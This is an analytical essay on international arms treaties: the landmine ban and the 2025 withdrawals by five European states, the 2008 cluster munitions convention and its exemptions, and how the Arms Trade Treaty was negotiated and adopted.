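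China belongs in that group. It still holds mines, by its own account fewer than five million, but it has fought no land war since the treaty was made. It has stopped exporting the types of mine that the 1996 CCW protocol forbids, sends observers to the treaty's meetings and has usually voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the ban. None of this has required China to give up much, and it is not a reliable guide to what China would do in a war.

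### The United States under four policies

The United States is the most informative case, because it changed its landmine rules repeatedly while its legal position stayed the same. American forces last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2004 President George W. Bush dropped Clinton's conditional promise to join the treaty. President Barack Obama moved back towards it in 2014. In June his administration said it would not produce or acquire any more anti-personnel mines, and in September it ruled out using them outside the Korean peninsula and undertook to destroy stocks not needed there. The United States was then following most of the treaty without having signed it.

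In January 2020 President Donald Trump cancelled that policy and allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines in any theatre. President Joe Biden restored the Obama limits in June 2022, but made an exception in November 2024 when he approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine. American officials said that the mines ran on batteries and would go inert within hours or weeks. They also said that Russia had begun to attack with small groups of soldiers on foot, against whom such mines are effective. The United States had not exported anti-personnel mines for three decades, and Ukraine is a party to the treaty, which forbids it to acquire them. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary in Trump's second administration, ordered the Pentagon to abandon Biden's policy and its geographical limits.

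So the stigma influenced American policy, but only under presidents who were sympathetic to the ban, and one of them set it aside when an ally was losing ground. Each reversal required only an executive decision. A party to the treaty, by contrast, must give notice and wait before withdrawing, and in most democracies its parliament must vote. In 2025, five governments' moves to withdraw tested whether those extra steps restrain a government that has made up its mind.

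### Russia and the rules it had accepted

Russia inherited the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines, which outside researchers have in recent years estimated at more than 26 million. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has used them extensively since 2014 and on a mass scale since 2022, with "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (quoted in Global Rift). Russia also appears to be making new mines. As of February 2026, Ukraine's national mine action platform estimated that about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, might contain mines or unexploded munitions.

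Russia also failed to follow a mine treaty it had agreed to, so its exclusion from the making of the landmine ban does not by itself explain its conduct. It had joined the 1996 CCW protocol, which states, including Russia, negotiated by consensus. The protocol requires armies to mark and record minefields and forbids booby traps in many everyday objects and places. Russian forces in Ukraine have scattered mines over unmarked farmland and left booby traps in homes.

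### Five states leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, because the military threat to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland's government announced the same intention on 1 April. All five parliaments approved leaving by large majorities, with fewer than 50 members in total voting against.

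| State | Vote in parliament, 2025 | For and against | UN received notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April | 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May | 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June | 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June | 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June (lower house) | 413 to 15 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

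No state had ever left the treaty before. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025.

The governments gave much the same reasons. They said that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed their security, that Russia was free to use mines, and that they did not want to go without a weapon an attacker would use against them. Finland has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and relies on reservists to defend it, so it could also argue that mines would slow an advance while the army mobilised. People who doubt that states would keep to an AI agreement without their rivals have since borrowed this reasoning. Clinton made a very similar case in 1997 for keeping mines in Korea, which most of Europe rejected at the time.

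Specialists disagree about whether the mines would help. Military analysts have said that the mines could slow Russian advances in Ukraine, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Fahad Ahmed, a legal adviser at the ICRC, doubts that anti-personnel mines "retain any operational relevance", given that armies with modern equipment have breached minefields within hours. The two views are partly compatible, because a minefield that delays an attacker for some hours under artillery fire may be worth having even if nobody expects it to stop an army. Neither side has shown how much anti-personnel mines add to the anti-tank mines that every party to the treaty may keep.

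The withdrawals were soon followed by plans to acquire and manufacture mines. Finland's plan to acquire one million became public in October 2026. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned of civilian casualties and damage to humanitarian law. A month later, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland planned to manufacture millions of mines between them. Deminers destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). If Finland laid all one million of its mines, clearing them at that rate would take almost nine years.

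The five still belong to the 1996 protocol and must follow its rules on marking and recording minefields. Canada, which leads a NATO brigade in Latvia, and Germany, which is stationing one in Lithuania, remain parties to the ban, so their soldiers may not lay anti-personnel mines or help anyone else lay them.

### The exit clause and Ukraine's "suspension"

The dates in the table follow from Article 20 of the treaty. A party that wants to leave must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General (who keeps the treaty's official documents) and the Security Council, and must explain its reasons in full. Its withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains a party until the conflict is over. A country that gave notice in peacetime and came under attack in the fifth month would have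 to fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines.

So a government that fears an invasion has reason to leave well before one happens. A right to withdraw in an emergency, which the United States demanded in Oslo, might have kept the five states in the treaty longer. It would also have let Ukraine leave in 2022, along with any other party at war.

Ukraine had been a party to the treaty since 2006. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving it, but Article 20 barred Ukraine from leaving until the war ended. On 18 July Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The difference matters legally because Article 20 does not mention suspension.

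Ukraine's best argument for suspending the landmine ban comes from outside the treaty. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were essential to their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, also proposed in 2011 that a state acting in self-defence may suspend treaties incompatible with defending itself.

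The objections are strong. The mine ban allows no exceptions, and its withdrawal clause expressly covers war, so its drafters foresaw one. The Commission's commentary excludes treaties meant to apply in armed conflict from the right it proposed. If a party at war could suspend its obligations, the rule that keeps it from withdrawing during a war would have no purpose. NPA's *States Parties Affirm* records formal objections from Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. In the final report of their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the parties declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They held that Ukraine remained fully bound and asked it to keep working with them.

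Ukraine's conduct did not obviously change. UN Peacekeeping reported signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, beginning before the announcement, and the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using mines. Few governments that support Ukraine would have wanted to punish it, even if the treaty had included penalties. The declaration did deny other parties a precedent. If they had accepted the suspension, any of them could have set the ban aside on the first day of a war.

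The parties met again in Geneva on 30 November 2026, for a session due to end on 4 December. On the opening day, the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for condemnation of any use of anti-personnel mines, "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances" (ICRC (2026)). The treaty had reached 166 parties in 2025, when the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. After five states left and Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, it had 162 when the meeting opened. Thirty-five states are outside the treaty, including the five that left.

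### Did the ban fail its first real test?

Five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia have left the treaty, and no other state has. The five joined between 2003 and 2012, when most European governments thought a Russian attack unlikely, and left when they came to think it possible. Their departures can be read as evidence that the ban held them only while they had little use for mines. On this reading, the continued membership of the other parties is weak evidence of the ban's strength, since most of them face no invasion. All five relied on the argument that Russia, their likeliest enemy, was free to use mines, which they could not have argued if the ban had included Russia.

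Russian membership would not necessarily have prevented the withdrawals. Russia has ignored parts of the 1996 protocol, and in 2023 it left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban. Its neighbours would have had good reason to doubt a Russian promise about mines, particularly under a treaty with such weak inspection, and they might still have left a little later, after the first Russian violation.

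The states that stayed in the treaty or joined it support a more hopeful reading. Norway, the sixth NATO member on Russia's border, kept to the ban, and its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, publicly regretted Finland's decision to withdraw. Norway had belonged to the core group and hosted the final negotiations, which suggests that a government's history with a treaty can outweigh its geography, though its border with Russia is short and remote. Lebanon joined during a crisis of its own, while neighboring Israel and Syria remained outside (Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026)). Its accession is a better sign than that of Tonga or the Marshall Islands, which have no land borders to defend. The treaty's president, Eunice Tembo Luambia of Zambia, said that the stigma against landmines "endures and continues to grow" (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins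 Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026)). It is fair to say that the stigma endures in most countries, but the claim that it is growing is hard to reconcile with new factories in two European countries that had destroyed their stocks within the past 15 years.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the treaty changed what states did or merely attracted states that did not want mines. Finland destroyed a million mines, which supports the first view, but its plan for a million new ones suggests that the change lasted only while the threat stayed low. The treaty may restrain governments that only mildly want a weapon but fail to restrain those that believe they need it to survive.

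The clearest evidence for deciding between the two readings would be a withdrawal by a state with no reason to fear Russia, which would show that the example had spread. If another five or ten years pass without one, the damage will look local. Part of the norm would survive if the five withdrawing states only stored mines for an emergency, but not if they laid them in peacetime or sold them abroad. Exports would be especially significant, because the near-disappearance of the mine trade is one of the few changes that affected states outside the treaty as well as its members.

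The end of the war in Ukraine would be another test of whether the withdrawals are temporary. They would look temporary if Ukraine then destroyed its remaining mines and the states that withdrew rejoined once they felt safer. If those states kept their new stocks even after the threat receded, the ban would have lost them for good. The number of parties is a much weaker guide, because a dozen accessions by states without armies would raise the total but would not make up for losing Finland.

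## The Oslo process and the cluster munitions ban of 2008

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Armies use it against targets that are spread out or hard to locate exactly, such as infantry in the open or a column of vehicles. The attack endangers anyone else in the area, and many submunitions do not explode when they land. Like landmines, these duds can kill or injure whoever disturbs them years later.

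Even a low failure rate leaves many duds. An American M26 rocket carries 644 submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026), and its launcher can fire twelve rockets in about a minute. If 5% of the submunitions fail, one volley leaves almost 390 duds. Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, most of them in the last three days of the war, and UN deminers estimated that they left up to a million duds.

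### From Geneva to Dublin

CCW members had agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing explosives after a war, but it put no limits on cluster munitions. Several governments proposed talks on a protocol for these weapons before the CCW's review conference of November 2006, which took place a few months after the war in Lebanon. Others objected, and the proposal failed because the CCW decides by consensus. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own negotiations.

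Norway and its core group (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru) copied the landmine talks closely, including the deadline and the entry pledges. Forty-nine governments met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 46 of them endorsed the Oslo Declaration, which committed them to conclude a treaty by 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Japan, Poland and Romania declined. Both campaigners and several governments with modern stocks could support this wording, because the campaigners thought it covered every cluster munition and the governments thought it excluded theirs.

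Conferences in Lima in May 2007 and Vienna in December discussed the elements of a treaty, and attendance grew to more than 100 states. Delegates in Vienna argued mainly about the M85, a submunition with a back-up fuse meant to destroy it if it failed on impact. Tests had suggested that only about 1% would remain live. Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defence research institute and Colin King, a British bomb disposal expert, had examined places in Lebanon where Israel had fired the M85, and they found a failure rate of about 10%. Their report made it much harder to argue that the treaty should exempt weapons with self-destruct devices.

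By the Wellington conference of February 2008, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and others wanted changes to the core group's draft. They asked for a narrower definition of cluster munitions, protection for joint operations with the United States and, in some cases, a transition period during which they could keep using banned weapons. The core group left its text unchanged, attached their proposals in a compendium and sent both to the final conference in Dublin. It did this so that the dissatisfied governments could endorse the Wellington Declaration, which was the condition for full participation in Dublin.

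The Dublin conference's final document lists 107 participating states and 20 observers. The entry pledge quite accurately separated governments willing to give up cluster munitions from those that were not. None of the 18 states now known to make the weapons, or to reserve the right to, was a full participant. Seven of them (Egypt, Greece, Poland, Romania, Singapore, Turkey and Ukraine) observed, and the other eleven, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed away. But some participants had large stockpiles to give up. Britain, France and Germany together held well over 100 million submunitions.

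The talks opened on 19 May 2008. Britain had hoped to keep two types of cluster munition, one of which used the M85. On 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up both, and the same day the conference agreed to a text proposed by its Irish president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh. Delegates formally adopted the text, which contained no transition period, on 30 May. Ninety-four states signed the treaty in Oslo on 3 December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications. Some full participants, such as Estonia and Finland, never joined.

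### Which weapons fall outside the ban

The finished treaty, the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), prohibits the use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Each party has eight years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its land, and can ask the other parties for more time. The treaty defines a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that release only smoke, flares or electronic effects, and those meant solely for air defence. It also leaves out any munition that passes all five of these tests:

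- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs down.

Germany, France and Sweden had the most at stake in this exemption. Germany makes an artillery shell called SMArt 155, and France and Sweden make a similar one called BONUS. Each releases two heavy submunitions that search the ground for an armoured vehicle and fire at it. Both shells pass the treaty's tests, so they remain legal, and member governments have supplied them to Ukraine.

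The M85 fails the first four tests. It weighs about 300 grams, armies pack dozens into a shell, it does not search for a target and its back-up fuse is mechanical. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb, searches for vehicles much as the German shell does, but the exemption does not cover it because it releases 40 small warheads from ten canisters.

Campaigners had opposed any exemption based on technology because the M85's fuse had performed far worse than its maker promised. Some also disliked a rule that let rich countries keep their newest weapons while poorer ones gave up the only kind they had. These complaints are fair, but the treaty's criteria are stricter than the exemptions governments had asked for. A limit on the number of submunitions restricts the damage even if every electronic device fails, so a SMArt shell whose two submunitions are both duds leaves deminers only two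 objects to find. A treaty that relied on a maximum failure rate, which the United States preferred, would have depended on tests that nobody could repeat on a battlefield.

### Fighting beside states that keep the weapon

Article 1 also forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. In 2008 troops from Britain, Canada, Australia and most of Europe were serving with American forces in Afghanistan, and their governments worried that an officer who planned an operation or called for air support could be guilty of assisting if an American aircraft dropped a cluster bomb. Stephen Mull, a State Department official, added to this worry during the Dublin conference by warning that the draft could even stop American warships from joining treaty members in disaster relief.

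Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan pressed hardest for a remedy, which became Article 21. Its third paragraph allows parties to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty "that might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". The fourth paragraph still bars a party from using, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions itself, or from expressly requesting their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. A Canadian officer can therefore call for an American air strike without asking what the aircraft is carrying.

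Critics objected that the clause undercuts the ban on assistance. Exclusive control is rare in a coalition, where the country that flies the aircraft normally chooses the bomb. The article also does not address whether a party may let an ally store cluster munitions on its territory or move them through it. Human Rights Watch and many governments hold that the ban on assistance still forbids this, but Australia's 2012 law expressly permits visiting forces to do both. Canada's law allows Canadian commanders in joint operations to direct activities that may involve an ally's use of the weapon. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in Dublin, left the government in protest at the bill.

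The landmine treaty has a similar ban on assistance and no equivalent of Article 21, yet NATO members still operated with the United States. That suggests the allies exaggerated the legal danger. However, the United States had largely stopped using anti-personnel mines by then, whereas it had used cluster munitions in Afghanistan and Iraq only a few years before Dublin, so the problem was more likely to arise with cluster munitions.

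The negotiators allowed American allies to fight beside a user of cluster munitions, but the first two paragraphs of Article 21 partly offset this concession. They oblige parties to urge states outside the treaty to join and to make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The landmine treaty has no such duty.

### The weaker protocol of 2011

The United States still hoped to regulate cluster munitions through the CCW in Geneva. CCW members spent nearly seven weeks in 2008 negotiating their own protocol without reaching agreement, and continued for three more years. At their review conference in November 2011, they considered a text that the United States strongly supported and that other states with large stockpiles, including Russia, China, India and Israel, were willing to discuss.

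The draft would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that had a safeguard, such as a self-destruct device, or a failure rate of no more than 1%. They could also have waited up to twelve years before applying the ban to newer weapons that met neither condition.

The protocol's supporters made a strong argument based on how many weapons it would cover. By American estimates, states outside the Oslo treaty held 85 to 90% of the world's cluster munitions. American officials said the protocol's 1980 cut-off alone would have applied to more than two million US cluster munitions, about a third of the country's stockpile. All the parties to the Oslo treaty together have destroyed about 1.5 million. The protocol would not have loosened any party's obligations under the stricter Oslo treaty, and some of that treaty's parties, including France, Germany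 and Japan, were prepared to go on negotiating.

Austria, Mexico and Norway led the opposition, with the Red Cross and the campaign groups. They argued that the protocol would set humanitarian law back by authorising, for the first time, a weapon that an existing treaty banned. Governments could have cited a UN-sponsored protocol to justify using newer cluster munitions, and countries outside the full ban would have had less reason to join it. The immediate concessions were also smaller than they looked, because weapons made before 1980 were already more than thirty years old and armies would soon have had to scrap many of them. The 1% limit was a weak safeguard too, since the M85 had met it only on the test range.

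On 25 November 2011, the last day of the negotiations, Costa Rica read out a statement on behalf of 50 countries saying that the text did not have consensus, and the talks collapsed. Supporters of the ban, who had left Geneva in 2006 because the consensus rule let a minority block them, had used that rule to stop a text that the major military powers wanted.

The main drawback of blocking a CCW protocol on cluster munitions became visible in November 2017. The Pentagon had promised in 2008 to stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1% after 2018. It dropped that promise a year before the deadline and kept its older weapons until it could replace them. A protocol would have been harder to abandon, and the Senate might well have approved it, since it had approved three CCW protocols in 2008. It would probably have restrained Russia only slightly, given how Russia treated the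 protocol on mines. The protocol's opponents therefore gave up a modest but real limit on the United States to protect the stigma against cluster munitions. Their decision looks sound only if the stigma has since restrained states outside the ban at least as much as the protocol would have.

### Members and outsiders since 2010

The members have kept their promises. Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions and 179 million submunitions. These figures come from the 2026 edition of *Cluster Munition Monitor*, a yearly report by the campaign's researchers, as summarized in Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Bulgaria and Slovakia finished destroying their stocks in 2023, and Peru and South Africa in 2024. Six parties still keep live munitions for training and research. Germany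 has the most, with 50 munitions containing 3,150 submunitions.

Researchers have not confirmed that any party to the convention has used cluster munitions. The doubtful case is Mali, a party where someone used them in May 2026, but investigators could not establish who.

States outside the convention have not shown the same restraint. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Iran repeatedly fired them into Israel in 2026. Researchers also received reports of use by Israel, Pakistan, Houthi forces and possibly the United States but could not verify them.

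The Monitor recorded at least 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, one of its highest totals and an increase of nearly 240% on the year before, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026). Ukraine accounted for 927 of them. Civilians made up 87% of the casualties whose status was known. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and duds caused 117, but the duds left by the 2025 attacks will cause more casualties in later years.

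A state's vote in the General Assembly is a poor guide to whether it makes or uses cluster munitions. Each year since 2015 the Assembly has voted on a resolution supporting the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists 20 states outside the treaty that regularly vote in favour. They include China, which still makes cluster munitions, and Thailand, which used them against Cambodia in 2025. The resolution received between 144 and 148 votes in favour each year from 2021 to 2023, 121 in 2024 and 138 in December 2025. Only Russia and the United States voted against it in 2025, the United States for the first time.

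### Makers and investors

Some of the ban supporters' best evidence that stigma can affect outsiders comes from companies. A manufacturer in a country outside the treaty may still need shareholders and customers in countries that joined. Norway's state pension fund began excluding cluster munition makers in 2005. Belgium banned investment in them in 2007, and at least ten other parties to the treaty later passed similar laws. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counted 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in such companies in 2017, and 88 with about $9 billion in late 2018.

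Much of that fall reflected changes in PAX's list of companies, from which two American firms had disappeared, including Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs. In May 2016 the Obama administration held up deliveries of Textron's Sensor Fuzed Weapon to Saudi Arabia, whose air force had used the bombs in Yemen. Three months later Textron announced that it would end production, citing fewer orders and the difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. Although the United States had refused to sign the treaty, the stigma against cluster bombs still affected Textron through the government's control of exports.

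The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha, which also sells solar panels to Europe, instead moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020. This solved the problem for Hanwha's investors, but the weapons stayed in production. State-owned firms are even less vulnerable to pressure from banks.

Some of the gains have since reversed. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense. The Monitor also found signs that the United States intends to resume its own production. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the report, also lists new production in China, India, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Investor pressure worked while governments ordered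 few cluster munitions, but it has not stopped production now that they want more.

### Ukraine and the American transfers

Russia has used cluster munitions throughout its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has used them too. In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions as part of an $800 million package that Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, announced (Ukrinform's *Pentagon announces new assistance package to Ukraine containing cluster munitions*). Ukraine was short of ordinary artillery shells, and the United States had large stocks of cluster munitions. American officials argued that Ukraine would use them on its own land and had promised to record where. They said no more than 2.35% of the submunitions would fail to explode.

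That rate was above the limit in American law, which since 2009 has barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate over 1%. President Biden used a provision that lets a president override such limits for vital security interests. He approved at least seven transfers by October 2024 and did not disclose the quantities. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Spain publicly restated their opposition to the weapon, in line with their duty to discourage its use. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the treaty as foreign minister in 2008, said that Germany still opposed cluster munitions but could not obstruct the United States in the circumstances. American cluster munitions bound for Ukraine then passed through a US Army depot in Germany.

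The State Department told Congress in August 2026 that it was prepared to let Turkey make a larger transfer, selling Ukraine old American-designed weapons for $256 million. The last column of the table applies the Pentagon's 2023 failure rate, which is probably too low for munitions more than 30 years old.

| Weapon | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions | Duds at 2.35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
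| M39 ATACMS missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 | about 1,600 |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 | about 38,200 |
| M509A1 artillery shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 | about 198,800 |

That would be roughly 239,000 duds in all. Deminers in the treaty's member states destroyed 64,898 cluster munition remnants in 2025.

Turkey had long declared that it would neither use nor transfer cluster munitions, as Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show* points out, so its plan to send them to Ukraine is evidence against counting such declarations as effects of the ban. One of the companies due to handle the shipment is Bulgarian, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine buys 70 ATACMS missiles, other US weapons from Turkey*, and Bulgaria, as a party to the treaty, must stop companies under its jurisdiction from transferring cluster munitions. Article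 21 would be a weak defence, because it covers military cooperation and expressly does not authorise a party to transfer the weapons itself.

Congress let its 15-day period for objections pass. Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara later said that negotiations were continuing (bne IntelliNews' *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*).

### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania took part in the Dublin negotiations and joined the treaty. On 18 July 2024 its parliament voted by 103 to 1 to leave (Via Baltica's *Lithuania* (2024)), and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, after six months' notice. No state had previously left a treaty that bans a whole class of weapon on humanitarian grounds.

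Lithuania's government argued that the country should not give up a weapon that Russia would certainly use in a war, and it later made the same argument about landmines. It was especially interested in ATACMS missiles with cluster warheads, which its HIMARS launchers can fire, according to James Madison University's *Lithuania Reconsiders Cluster Munition Ban* (2024). Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the treaty, so Lithuania was the only state on that stretch of NATO's border to have given up the weapon.

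Qatar Tribune's *Lithuania to use cluster munitions to improve defence fearing Russia* reports that the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, added that allies could not use cluster munitions on Lithuanian territory or even carry them across it. Article 21 exists largely to deal with this problem. Under Australia's reading, an ally could have moved the weapons through Lithuania, and American shipments had already crossed Germany. Lithuania took the stricter view of the treaty that campaigners favour, and then cited it as a reason to leave. A clearer clause on transit might have resolved the minister's complaint about allies, but it would not have met Lithuania's wish for missiles of its own.

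The other parties expressed "deep regret", invited Lithuania to return and worried that its withdrawal had set a precedent for other humanitarian treaties. The moves to leave the landmine ban began twelve days after Lithuania's exit took effect. No other state had left the cluster munitions treaty by September 2026. Vanuatu had joined a year earlier, bringing the total to 112 parties.

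## The Arms Trade Treaty: drafted by consensus, adopted by vote

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013, requires governments to assess exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships, and to refuse some of them. Unlike the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, it does not ban any kind of weapon. Such a treaty depends heavily on the big exporters taking part, because a buyer that one country turns away can go to another. Its supporters therefore accepted a consensus rule to win the support of the United States, the largest exporter, and turned to a vote only after three other states blocked consensus.

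### The price of American support

The idea for the treaty came from outside governments. Small Arms Survey (2014) traces it to a code of conduct for arms sales that Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, drew up in 1997 with other winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. In December 2006 the UN General Assembly took up the idea in resolution 61/89, asking governments whether a treaty was feasible and setting up a group of experts. The United States cast the only vote against. It also opposed a 2008 resolution that opened the discussion to every UN member.

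The Obama administration reversed this position in October 2009. According to the Arms Control Association, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton promised support "as long as that Conference operates under the rule of consensus decision-making". On 30 October the First Committee approved a negotiating conference for 2012 that would work by consensus. The vote was 153 to 1, with Zimbabwe opposed and 19 abstentions.

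Clinton argued that consensus would win the widest support and prevent loopholes. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Supports Arms Trade Treaty Process* (2009) reports that observers thought Washington also wanted to keep a second treaty from going ahead without it so soon after the ban on cluster munitions. The consensus rule secured US support, but it also gave a veto to China, India, Pakistan and Russia, which abstained and had promised nothing in return.

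Amnesty International and Oxfam, which had campaigned for the treaty, warned that the bargain could fatally weaken the treaty by giving every state a veto. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that opposed the treaty, objected that the United States could not guarantee that the conference would keep to consensus. The foundation turned out to be right, though it did not foresee that the United States would help other states get round the rule.

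### Two conferences without agreement

The first conference met in New York from 2 to 27 July 2012. Its president, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, circulated a draft on the day before the deadline. On the last day the United States said it needed more time. Russia and several other states then said the same, and the conference ended without a treaty. The American presidential election was less than four months away, and 51 senators had just written to President Obama to oppose any treaty that restricted civilian gun ownership.

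Supporters had the General Assembly convene a second conference for March 2013, under the same consensus rule and with the July draft as its starting point. They could have put the draft to a vote in the Assembly in 2012, but the largest exporter had just declined to accept it, and many supporters thought it was too weak.

Peter Woolcott of Australia presided over the second conference, which opened on 18 March. He issued three revised texts in two weeks and presented the last on 27 March, leaving governments a day to consider it. When he moved to adopt it on 28 March, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Iran complained that exporters would judge importers by subjective standards and that the text did not ban sales to aggressors. North Korea called it unbalanced, and Syria wanted a ban on arming rebel groups. Kimball points out in *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly* that all three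 also had more immediate reasons to object. Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes, and the Syrian government needed Russian and Iranian weapons for its civil war.

Mexico then proposed that Woolcott adopt the text anyway, because the UN had no agreed definition of consensus. Nigeria, Japan, Costa Rica, Chile and Colombia agreed that three states could not block it. The United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* (2013) records that Syria's delegate responded by reading out a legal opinion that consensus meant adoption without formal objection. Russia, which had not blocked the text, called the Mexican proposal an "unacceptable manipulation". Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus.

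### Taking the text to the Assembly

Speaking for itself and eleven other states, including the United States, Kenya proposed instead to send the text to the General Assembly for a vote. By midnight, 90 countries had joined the effort.

The consensus rule applied only to the conference. In the General Assembly, any UN member can propose a resolution and a majority can pass it. The supporters attached Woolcott's text to a two-page resolution that adopted the treaty and asked the Secretary-General to open it for signature on 3 June. Australia had rescued the nuclear test ban in much the same way in 1996. The method requires a finished text, so it worked five days after the March conference but would have been little use in 2009.

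The Assembly voted on 2 April 2013. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'* (2013) lists 154 votes in favour, 3 against, 23 abstentions and 13 members absent. The same three states voted against. Angola is listed as abstaining but told the Assembly that day that it was joining the majority. Alley's *Firing Blanks* gives a later revised total of 156 in favour.

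Russia, China and India abstained, as did large arms buyers such as Egypt, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Several objected to the procedure as well as the text. China said that a treaty without consensus would not become universal, and Egypt called the vote "a dangerous precedent". Pakistan voted in favour but insisted that the vote did not change the meaning of consensus in other UN talks. Such governments could tolerate Kenya's route more easily than Mexico's, which would have weakened their veto in every forum that works by consensus.

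### How the prospect of a vote affected the talks

Delegates in March knew that the Assembly might still adopt a text that a state had blocked at the conference. When the Assembly convened the second conference, it asked the conference's president to report back as soon as possible after the last day. A state that objected would therefore be blamed for obstruction and might delay the treaty by only a few days.

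This probably explains why so many unhappy governments did not block the text. Reaching Critical Will (2013), a disarmament group that monitored the talks, counted four states (Bolivia, Cuba, Indonesia and Venezuela) that said they would not support the text but did not join the three in blocking it. Eight more, including India and Russia, expressed serious reservations. According to The Moscow Times' *Iran, North Korea, Syria Block UN Arms Trade Treaty*, Russia and China made clear that they would not have blocked the text.

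The text also became stricter between the two conferences. The July draft banned transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" atrocities, a purpose that hardly any exporter would admit to. The final text bans transfers when the exporter knows the buyer would use the arms to commit atrocities. The number of ratifications needed for entry into force fell from 65 to 50. India had wanted to shield its defence cooperation agreements from the treaty, but the final text protects only agreements between parties to the treaty. Liechtenstein's delegate called the result much stronger than anything the July conference would have adopted.

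The prospect of a vote was one of several causes of these changes. Obama had won re-election in November, which made it easier for his negotiators to agree to a text, and delegates had eight more months to consult. But the prospect of a vote helps to explain why Woolcott could present a final text and allow only a day for reactions. If Iran's veto had been final, he would have had to keep bargaining with Iran. Iran complained that some of the wording had never come up in the consultations, and Singapore, which voted in favour, regretted that late additions had left little room for debate.

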